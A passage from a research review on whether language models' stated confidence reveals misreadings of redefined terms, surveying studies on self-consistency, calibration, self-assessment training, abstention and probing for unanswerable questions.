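|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0001 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.006 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.998 |

If a model chooses the same misreading of a term 90% of the time, ten sampled answers will all share it about one time in three, and a majority vote will almost always select it. Sampling more answers makes the problem worse, because the vote becomes even more likely to select the reading the model most often chooses. A correct reading chosen 90% of the time would produce the same pattern, so agreement shows how consistently the model chooses a reading but not whether that reading is correct.

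In Wu and Xiao's data, the majority answer was still wrong on 142 of the 229 questions (62%). After voting, 65% of the errors on redefined words remained, compared with 43% of the errors on words used in their ordinary meaning.

Puzzlingly, all ten repeats gave the correct answer for another 61 of the 229 errors. With randomness off, a model that answers with a single letter picks the most probable one, so the correct letter should have had a probability of at most one half on those questions. Ten correct answers in a row would then happen less than once in a thousand tries. The two runs probably differed in something besides randomness. Disagreement among the repeats cannot flag these 61 errors, because the repeats all agree, but comparing the repeats with the original answer would have caught them all. The AUROC for disagreement may therefore understate how well asking again can detect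 errors, though it still would not detect the 93 stable errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found the same weakness on questions of general and scientific knowledge. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. A detector based on disagreement between answers reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked a little better on self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

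Tan and colleagues suggest consulting a different model, because self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. Wu and Xiao found much more overlap. DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. The 9.6% and 78% figures are not strictly comparable, since Wu and Xiao counted any error on the same question. But a real difference is plausible, because models have different gaps in factual knowledge but have all learned much the same ordinary meaning of "trademark". A second model may well share the first one's misreading.

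### Source definitions and prior glosses

If users can't tell from a model's signals that a definition is missing, they might ask the model to explain the term before it answers. Wu and Xiao tested this by comparing three kinds of text. The source definition is the original wording. A drafted gloss is a short explanation that a model wrote after seeing the source. A prior gloss is the answering model's own explanation, which it wrote knowing the general subject but without seeing the source. The table gives DeepSeek Flash's accuracy (V4 on the synthetic questions, V4.1 on the others).

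| Questions | No definition | Source definition | Drafted gloss | Prior gloss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (761) | 69.9% | 96.6% | 94.9% | 70.8% |
| Reddit glossary terms (851) | 65.7% | 93.2% | 79.0% | 61.6% |
| Exchange documentation (250) | 67.2% | 94.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% |

On the synthetic questions, the source definition corrected 209 answers and made 6 correct ones wrong. DeepSeek's own prior gloss corrected 86 and made 79 wrong. Those 165 changes show that DeepSeek was using its gloss, but the gloss was about as likely to mislead it as to help. On Reddit the gloss did more harm than good, because a model cannot work out a community's private meaning for a word by thinking harder about the word.

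Word matching accounts for some of the gain from the drafted gloss. The options in the synthetic questions often shared words with the gloss, and a rule that picked the option with the most shared words gave the keyed answer 69% of the time. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions where this rule found no such cue in any of the three texts. Accuracy there was 61.7% with no definition, 91.1% with the source definition, 88.3% with the drafted gloss and 54.4% with the prior gloss. The source definition still had an advantage on these questions, and the prior gloss appeared to be worse than no definition.

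The one good use of a prior gloss is to help someone who already has the document find the terms a model is likely to take in the wrong sense. Wu and Xiao measured how far the gloss's meaning was from the source definition, and this distance separated redefined terms from ordinary ones in the synthetic vocabulary almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. The distance was much worse at predicting how many errors on a term the source definition would fix, with a correlation of 0.30 on the synthetic terms and about 0.10 on the other two sets where they tried it.

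### Contracts

Wu and Xiao ran two separate tests on contracts, and supplying definitions helped much more in the second. In the first, GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 questions, and adding the extracted definition raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. The definition corrected 163 of the 320 original errors but introduced 83 new ones. The second test had 671 questions built around the definitions themselves, and accuracy rose from 77.2% to 90.3% with a drafted gloss and to 98.2% with the contract's own wording.

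The larger set contained many hard questions by design. To choose it, Wu and Xiao had Qwen2.5-7B read 6,529 contract questions without the definitions and gave each a risk score,

R = 1 − p,

where p is the probability the small model assigned to the keyed answer. They divided the questions into five bands by score and drew 300 from each. GPT-5.6-terra's error rate rose from 1.0% in the lowest band to 52.3% in the highest, and weighting the bands by size gives 13.2% for the whole collection. The trademark question scored higher than 99.7% of the others.

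The risk score does far better than any confidence signal, scoring 0.848 at ranking DeepSeek's errors on the synthetic questions. But the small model needs the answer key to compute it, so the score can help a tester choose hard questions but cannot warn a user about a live one. The score also ranked errors well when words had their ordinary meanings, which suggests that it measures general difficulty rather than misreading specifically.

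With the definition in the prompt, 157 errors remained, and a model sorted them by apparent cause. It attributed 53 to the term's ordinary meaning prevailing over the definition, 39 to defects in the question, 35 to missing links to other parts of the contract and 15 to an inadequate definition. Wu and Xiao warn that these labels do not establish the real causes. If the first label is even roughly right, those 53 answers are the misreadings for which confidence scores would be most useful, but the study has none for them.

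### Jev's confidence with and without a gloss

Wu and Xiao measured confidence in both conditions for only one model, Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) explain in *Jev in Medicine* that Jev receives a description and a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer, but does not write text. TypeSafe AI trained Jev to make these probabilities match how often the answers are right, and derives a separate confidence score from them.

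| Questions | Wrong without a gloss | Wrong with a drafted gloss | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (761) | 41.8% | 4.6% | 0.643 | 0.815 |
| Reddit (1,391) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.660 | 0.790 |
| Contracts (671) | 32.3% | 11.3% | 0.636 | 0.868 |

Supplying the definition changed which of Jev's answers were wrong. That alone can raise the AUROC, so a higher AUROC doesn't by itself show that Jev became better at judging its own reliability. The earlier model with an AUROC of 0.75 was 90% confident in its ten right answers and five misreadings and 50% confident in its five slips. If a definition turned the misreadings into right answers and every confidence value stayed the same, the AUROC would rise to 1, even though the model would have learned only what a word means and nothing new about its own reliability.

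The earlier formula, r × a + (1 − r) × b, gives the same result. If a model doesn't account for the second meaning, its stated confidence is a, its chance of being right given the correct sense. Supplying the definition brings r close to 1, so that confidence becomes roughly accurate even though the model arrives at it in the same way.

Jev's AUROC also varies widely with the questions, even without glosses. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho measured 0.845 on medical examination questions, 0.766 on research abstracts and 0.645 on difficult diagnoses. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports 0.901 on another set. A change in which questions a model finds hard can therefore, alone, produce differences as large as those in Wu and Xiao's comparison.

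Even with an explanation of the term, Jev made about 35 errors on the synthetic questions, 287 on Reddit and 76 on contracts, and it was usually less confident in those answers than in its correct ones. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a model is less confident when it misreads a term. However, the study doesn't sort these errors by cause. Some may be slips or faulty questions. Others may come from the explanation itself, since the version drafted for the contract test evidently left out details in the original wording. Lower confidence would then be a sensible response to a vague explanation, rather than a sign that the model had detected its own misunderstanding of a clear one.

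### How much the answer keys can bear

Models wrote most of the questions and answer keys, and some are flawed. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both models supported the key on 18 of the 20 synthetic questions, 13 of the contract questions, 5 of those from the exchange's documentation and 3 of those from Reddit. One of the two human researchers then reviewed 27 questions, including 17 on which the models had disagreed, and judged 14 of the 27 invalid or unsupported by the source. One of the 14 depended on an exhibit redacted from the contract, and another offered only the letters A to D as options. The sample favoured disputed questions, so this result does not estimate the overall defect rate.

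Removing the 14 questions changed the risk score's AUROCs by at most 0.002. This provides little reassurance, because removing 14 questions among thousands could hardly have changed the AUROCs more, and the unreviewed answer keys are still in the data.

Wrong answer keys push the AUROC of a confidence measure towards 0.5, because a correct and confident answer is then counted as a confident mistake. On the synthetic questions, DeepSeek missed 13 of 456 with a drafted gloss and 130 without one. Even if all 13 had wrong keys and DeepSeek had answered them correctly from the start, with the same confidence as in its other correct answers, the AUROC for the remaining 117 errors would be about 0.63 instead of 0.617. Wrong keys therefore cannot be the main reason that DeepSeek's confidence predicted its errors so poorly. There is no similar rough estimate for Reddit or the exchange's documentation,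 where wrong keys may also have inflated the overlap between different models' errors.

The multiple-choice format is a more basic limitation, because DeepSeek had to pick one of four answers and could not ask for the definition, search for it or reply that the passage left the matter open. Even when models are offered such an option, they may rarely use it by default. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked Jev 100 questions about a fictional organ, with "I don't know or cannot answer" among the choices, and Jev chose it ten times. They did not tell Jev that some questions might be unanswerable or test whether its probabilities were lower on these 100 questions.

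### Confidence with the definition in the prompt

One other study, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), measures models' stated confidence when the prompt includes a definition. It asked nine models to label online comments as toxic, hateful or offensive and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The task redefines common words such as "toxic", because each of the five main datasets defines its category differently. Some count any disruptive behaviour in a game, while others require an attack on a group. The researchers gave the models either the dataset's own definition or one from another dataset.

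With the right definition, average confidence was 88.1% and accuracy was 82.0%. With the six borrowed definitions, confidence ranged from 85.0% to 90.6% and accuracy from 76.4% to 82.6%. Accuracy was lowest with a broad definition from gaming, but average confidence was still 88.5%, so overconfidence doubled from about 6 points to 12. The borrowed definitions did affect which comments the models flagged. Narrow ones led them to flag too few, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest led them to flag too many, by 9 to 13.

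Here the model's confidence fails to reveal that the definition is wrong, which is different from failing to reveal that the model misread it. A model that applies the gaming definition faithfully has understood its instructions, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the comments came from somewhere else. Casanova and colleagues likewise describe the reported confidence as certainty given the instructions. That confidence corresponds to a in the formula above, with no allowance for r.

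A second result bears more directly on misreading. The researchers checked whether definitions or examples corrected the errors that models made when they saw only the name of the category, such as "toxic". They corrected only 34.8% of the errors overall, including 51.8% of those made with 60% to 70% confidence and 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90%. Using low confidence to flag errors would therefore tend to miss some of those least likely to be corrected. The labels may partly explain this, since people disagree about what is toxic, and if a label is doubtful, a definition won't necessarily change a confident answer that conflicts with it. In Wu and Xiao's synthetic questions, where the right answer follows from an explicit rule, the source definition corrected 209 of 229 errors.

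Models sometimes react openly to a problem with the definitions themselves. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 declined to answer some questions when its definitions conflicted. Such a conflict is visible in the prompt, but when a model misreads a single clear definition, nothing there contradicts its reading.

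## Whether models can assess themselves, and whether training helps

If nothing in the prompt reveals a misreading, a model can become less confident only by assessing what it knows. Researchers have studied this kind of self-assessment since 2022, and some have trained models to do it better. Nearly all of them used questions that models answer from memory, so their results concern confidence in recalled facts rather than understanding of newly defined terms.

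### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures that later researchers still use. One of them, P(True), is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The models judged an answer better when they also saw several other answers they had given to the same question, probably because the alternatives made a weak answer easier to recognise. Seeing other answers would not help a model that misread a term the same way every time.

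P(IK), the "probability that I know", is a prediction the model makes before answering. The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, then fine-tuned it, updating its parameters so that it would predict how many of the 30 answers were right. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. On other tasks, its AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.69 for writing Python functions, 0.62 for maths word problems and 0.61 for completing stories.

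P(IK) also changed when the prompt included other text, although the training had used only questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%. Across many trivia questions, adding a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more.

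A model that reads a contract's definition should likewise become more confident, but it may become just as confident when it has misunderstood the definition. Suppose that adding a definition to the prompt raises a model's accuracy on 100 questions from 40% to 80%, and raises its P(IK) on every question from 40% to 80%. The model is perfectly calibrated both times, but with the definition, its P(IK) is the same for the 80 questions it gets right as for the 20 on which it misreads the definition. P(IK) would have to be lower on those 20 to reveal the misreadings, and comparing its averages with and without a source cannot show whether it is.

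In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues added hints to maths word problems and measured P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. Correct hints raised P(IK), and hints copied from unrelated problems lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower values than correct ones, but still partly fooled the model. P(IK) therefore reflected something about a hint's quality as well as its presence. A misread definition is most like the hints that led to a wrong answer, because it is relevant to the question and leads plausibly to a wrong answer.

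### Stated confidence in recent models

Models have become far more capable since 2022, but many are still overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems, but most were underconfident on science trivia and on questions about short reading passages.

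People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached, and to state the chance that the guess was close. When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave themselves a 34.2% chance on average, but the true chance was 9.6%. Models that reason at length before answering were better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the others. The difficulty of this task is clear from the question, but a question containing a redefined common word can look easy, so confidence may fall even less.

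ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence.

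The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. A model that always reports confidence equal to its accuracy, a, is perfectly calibrated and scores a(1 − a). For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which got 82.7% right, this would be 0.143. It scored 0.103, and lower is better, so its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. However, a quarter of the questions were about facts that no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Recognising a guess on such a question is much easier than recognising a misreading.

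Some newer models still give almost every answer a high confidence rating. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 varied its ratings more and was close to calibrated, though it became mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the relevant evidence.

A version of GPT-5.6 did better at ranking research problems by its chance of solving them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimated its chance on each. For the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. This is a good result for predictions made before starting work, especially since the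 model had already excluded problems it thought it was unlikely to settle.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, describes a task on which stated confidence was useless or misleading for five of six models. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered an exam question about happiness, and the models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, cautious style that suggested an adult. Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated weakly with being right (0.12). For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o it was negative, from −0.14 to −0.27, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

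Lee acknowledges that three texts are too few to show how common this problem is. The models also saw the same texts many times, so each correlation may mostly reflect which of the three a model was most confident about. But the task resembles reading a redefined common word, because a familiar cue points strongly to the wrong answer. Lee also found that a model could explain its mistakes even though it had been no less confident when it made them. After learning the right answers, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident model when matching the texts without background information.

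Models may also have useful information about their errors that their stated confidence does not reflect. In the abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, four models' confidence grades had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, while the rescaled probabilities of their answers had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75. Rescaling the grades reduced their calibration error to about 3 points or less but could not close the gap in AUROC. Training might close it if it taught models to use that information when they state their confidence.

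### How learning new facts affects the feeling of knowing

Psychologists call a person's sense that they could recall an answer, before they have recalled it, a feeling of knowing. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied a similar judgement in models and asked what happens to it when the model learns new facts. They asked models whether they could answer a question correctly and calculated

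J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of the two replies. A score near 1 means that the model judges that it can answer.

The researchers used a form of activation patching to find where the judgement forms. They corrupted the model's representation of the question's subject, then restored the original activations one layer, or stage of processing, at a time. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the judgement recovered most when they restored layers about two-thirds of the way through. Earlier research had located factual recall about one-third of the way through. This order suggests that the model first retrieves stored information and then assesses it, though it does not show that the assessment is accurate.

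Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on facts. All seven answered more questions correctly afterwards, but in six J became worse at separating the questions they could answer from those they couldn't. The researchers next fine-tuned the same models on this judgement.

| Model | Gain in accuracy from learning facts | AUROC at the start | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after also training the judgement |
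|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2 points | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 points | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12 points | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 points | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 points | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4 points | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 points | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Training the judgement raised the AUROC above its starting level in every model, and the models kept nearly all of their gains in accuracy.

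Some of the decline in AUROC after learning facts could occur without any change in how the model judges each question. If it learns the answers to questions it had judged it couldn't answer, the errors that remain are on questions it had judged it could. But this can't explain the whole decline. In a larger experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 trivia questions reduced the AUROC on new questions from 0.69 to 0.52. Accuracy on those questions also fell, from 67% to 55%, yet the model now judged that it could answer almost all of them.

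The researchers' remedy was to train the judgement separately, using snapshots of the model taken as it learned the facts, so the correct judgement for a question could change from "no" in an early snapshot to "yes" in a later one. They also taught the facts more gently and added a final stage that rewarded sound judgements. The combined method reached an AUROC of 0.81 and 69% accuracy on the new questions. But the judgement needed regular updating. Its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 when the researchers left it unchanged through two further rounds of learning, but stayed near 0.80 when they retrained it each round.

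These results show that a model can become better at answering without becoming better at judging its answers. However, they all concern facts stored in the model's parameters, so they do not show whether a model accurately updates its self-assessment after reading a new definition in a prompt.

Fu and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5 7B, partway through its solutions to maths problems, whether it could solve them. The more it had written, the closer its judgement moved to a firm yes or no. The AUROC in this test measured how well J predicted the model's own final yes or no, so the result doesn't show that reasoning made the judgement more accurate. A model that starts from the wrong sense of a term could also become more certain as it reasons.

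### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, fine-tuned models to state their confidence more accurately. For each training question, they sampled several answers and counted how often the most common one appeared. They then measured how often answers with that level of agreement were right and trained the model to state roughly that figure as its confidence. For example, if answers that appeared in nine samples out of ten were right 70% of the time, the model was trained to state about 70% confidence in such answers.

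The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini. For the last three subjects, the researchers had trained the model only on the first three.

| Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College-level subjects | 0.52 | 0.68 | 61 points | 5 points |
| Maths word problems | 0.53 | 0.76 | 75 points | 4 points |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.83 | 41 points | 8 points |
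| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 10 points | 18 points |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 23 points | 18 points |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 33 points | 20 points |

The model's accuracy hardly changed, so the better discrimination did not come from answering more questions correctly. The improvement partly carried over to new subjects. But it was small for law, the subject most relevant to contracts, and the increase in AUROC there was not statistically significant.

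The benefit of training did not carry over to a different way of expressing confidence. Models that had learned to rate single answers were generally no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training on the choice did not improve the ratings. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks improved both and raised its AUROC for law to 0.66. A model may therefore learn a particular way of reporting confidence rather than a general skill.

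Because the training targets come from agreement between answers, this method cannot teach a model to doubt its stable errors.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) based their training on whether the model's answers were right. They asked the model a trivia question and, in a separate prompt, whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for a right answer and one for correctly judging whether it knew. Using separate prompts prevented it from checking an answer it had already written. The point for a right answer removed the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and claim not to know.

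To train the model, they made many copies with small random changes to the parameters, scored each copy and moved the original towards the changes that scored best. They measured discrimination with

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model says it knows the answer, F is the same share for wrongly answered ones, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76.

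Five small open models had a d′ between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 after it. That put them level with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.94 and 0.95 without the training. Some of the small models also became more accurate, which could have affected their d′. But the smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, went from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy stayed at about 42%.

Park and colleagues also show why the accuracy of a model's self-judgements is misleading. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in the study, correctly judging whether it knew the answer 90.7% of the time, but its d′ was only 0.68. It answered 92.7% of the trivia questions correctly, so it would have been right more often if it had always said it knew the answer.

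The trained skill carried over to an unfamiliar prompt that told models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The share of questions that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model either answered correctly or declined when it would have been wrong rose from 60% to 78%. The new prompt required the same kind of judgement in a different format, unlike the switch between rating and choosing that Steyvers and colleagues tested.

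### Self-monitoring or an estimate of difficulty

A model could predict many of its own errors without monitoring itself, because some questions are hard for nearly every model and training could teach it which subjects and wordings tend to cause mistakes. Glenberg and Epstein's students seem to have done something similar when they relied on how good they were at physics or music.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same design trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. If P(IK) measured only a question's general difficulty, both models should have been more confident about the same group of questions.

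| | Questions only model A got right | Questions only model B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Instead, each model was more confident about the questions it got right itself. P(IK) therefore depended partly on the particular model, but the differences were only 5.5 and 6.8 points. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's results. Model B predicted its own results slightly better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. But model B predicted model A's results as well as model A did, with both at 0.863.

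Park and colleagues argue that their training produced real self-monitoring. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on facts about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.68. Because the events were fictional, familiarity from the model's original training can't explain this rise. But the model had studied half of the fictional questions during fine-tuning and answered about half correctly, so it may partly have recognised the ones it had practised.

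In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They found that models learn to use two different signals. Across models and subjects, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, but these figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from confidence stated in words and the second from a small predictor attached to the model.

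They then compared the trained confidence with the model's consistency,

C = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. C is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option, right or wrong, and 0 if it gives every option the same probability.

On questions close to the training material, confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on some kinds of arithmetic and predicted its results on another, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from the training, its confidence correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

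The signal that carries over to new subjects is the consistency of the model's own answers, so using it is a form of self-monitoring. However, a private definition in a contract is probably unlike anything in such training, so the model would tend to rely on consistency and miss a misreading that it makes consistently.

An estimate of difficulty might be more useful here. If the training included many redefined common words, a model could learn that a capitalised term with no definition in view often leads to mistakes, even when it shows no uncertainty about the meaning. This would give a user a reason to check, though it wouldn't show that the model had detected its own misreading of a particular term. Yax and colleagues tested only fairly small models answering without written reasoning, so larger models that reason first may combine the two signals differently.

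### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025) taught a model new words through examples and then asked it to explain them. This tests whether a model can describe its understanding of a word. They did not measure the model's confidence.

A model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding. Each training prompt used the word to describe the kind of answer wanted, and the answers all shared some property, such as being one sentence long. The training data included no definition of the word.

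The researchers then asked the model to describe the word or list synonyms for it. To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured how strongly the answers showed the property. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is

(x − b) / (t − b),

where x is the measured level of the property, b is its level in the model's ordinary answers and t is its level in the training answers.

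| Property of the training answers | Invented word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refuses the request | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually worked almost as well as the word itself. The clearest exception was the word for answers full of "like". The model could follow this word but not describe it well, which is the opposite of potemkin understanding, in which a model describes a concept correctly and then misapplies it.

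A description can also work without making sense to a person. The model offered "lack" as one synonym of the word for single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also shortened the answers of a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms.

A description can score well and still be inaccurate. The model learned one word from deliberately wrong answers, but described it as meaning incomplete or incoherent answers, often with truncated sentences. Such a description could score well if it led to bad answers, even of a different kind. In a post on the research, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt writes that we still don't know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

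The method also differs from reading a definition because it stores the new meaning in an embedding. When the researchers put ten examples in the prompt instead of training the embedding, Gemma-3-4B did much worse, though the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did well.

Plug-in evaluation could still help check a model's restatement of a contract's definition. A tester would replace the original definition with the restatement in a fresh prompt and ask about the same borderline cases. If the answers changed, the restatement probably altered the meaning. If they stayed the same, the model might have understood the definition or misread both versions in the same way.

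## Asking, abstaining and looking the definition up

Instead of guessing, a model that is unsure what a term means can ask the user, search the document for the definition, decline to answer, or answer while stating what it assumes the term means. It should search if the definition is elsewhere in the document, and ask if only the user knows it, perhaps because the parties to a contract replaced an exhibit after signing. A stated assumption is enough when one meaning is much more likely than the others and the user can easily correct it. When nobody can settle the meaning, the model should decline to give a single answer.

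Low confidence in an answer does not show which of these situations the model is in, since it may only mean that the arithmetic is difficult. A model can also be confident when a definition is missing, because an answer follows easily from the ordinary meaning. Even stating an assumption requires the model to realise that it is making one, and the models that Thota and colleagues asked about the flip-flop gave no sign of realising this. So a model needs to judge whether the question has a definite answer as posed (its "answerability") as well as whether its own answer is right.

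### Answer correctness and answerability

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether these two judgements are separate in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from SelfAware, which mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. Wagner trained simple classifiers to distinguish three kinds of response: right answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions. The classifiers used either the probabilities of the model's answer or the model's activations at the end of the prompt. A classifier that reads activations is called a probe.

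| What the classifier used | AUROC, right or wrong answer | AUROC, answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Activations | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The answer probabilities usually predicted wrong answers fairly well, but they hardly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. One reason is that the models got 58% to 72% of the answerable questions wrong, so their confidence was low on most of those too. In Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardised scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. A low score therefore could not show whether the model had made a mistake or the question was unanswerable.

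The near-perfect figures for activations are inflated because the unanswerable questions use different vocabulary. A classifier that saw only the words of each question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the 1,000 sampled questions rested on a false assumption. On this sample, the words alone gave an AUROC of 0.59, answer probabilities gave 0.50 to 0.58, and trained probes gave 0.69 to 0.73. Asking the models whether the question's premise was sound gave 0.64 to 0.67 in four models and 0.43 in the fifth.

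A model that reads "Trademarks" in the ordinary sense also relies on a false assumption, but one that is probably harder to detect. The assumptions in CREPE conflict with general knowledge that a model may have learned in training, but nothing in its training conflicts with the broad reading of one particular contract. A smaller test by Wagner suggests that strangeness also matters. When Gemma 2 2B answered questions about invented and real countries, its answer confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. Wu and Xiao found a similar contrast between invented words and redefined ones.

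Wagner also tried to use detection to improve the model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B answered 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, with or without an instruction to point out false assumptions.

| When the model received the instruction | False premises challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% |
| On 35% of questions, chosen at random | 26% | 20% |
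| On the 35% that a probe rated most doubtful | 42% | 14% |

The instruction alone made the model challenge almost all questions more often, including those with nothing wrong in them. The probe made its challenges more selective. Wagner says the probe roughly tripled the precision of the challenges, but the share that were justified rose only from 56% to 75%. In CREPE as a whole, about a quarter of the questions have a false premise. At that rate, the share of justified challenges would rise from 30% to 50%, so half would still be mistaken. Users of closed commercial models cannot run such a probe because they have no access to the activations.

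Requiring both signals before answering may work better than requiring only one. In the final test, with limits on how many unanswerable questions and wrong answers could get through, a rule that used both signals let Llama 3.1 8B give 12 of its 16 right answers. A rule based on confidence alone let it give 5. Sixteen answers are too few to estimate the size of that difference reliably.

### Refusing when the supplied text is flawed

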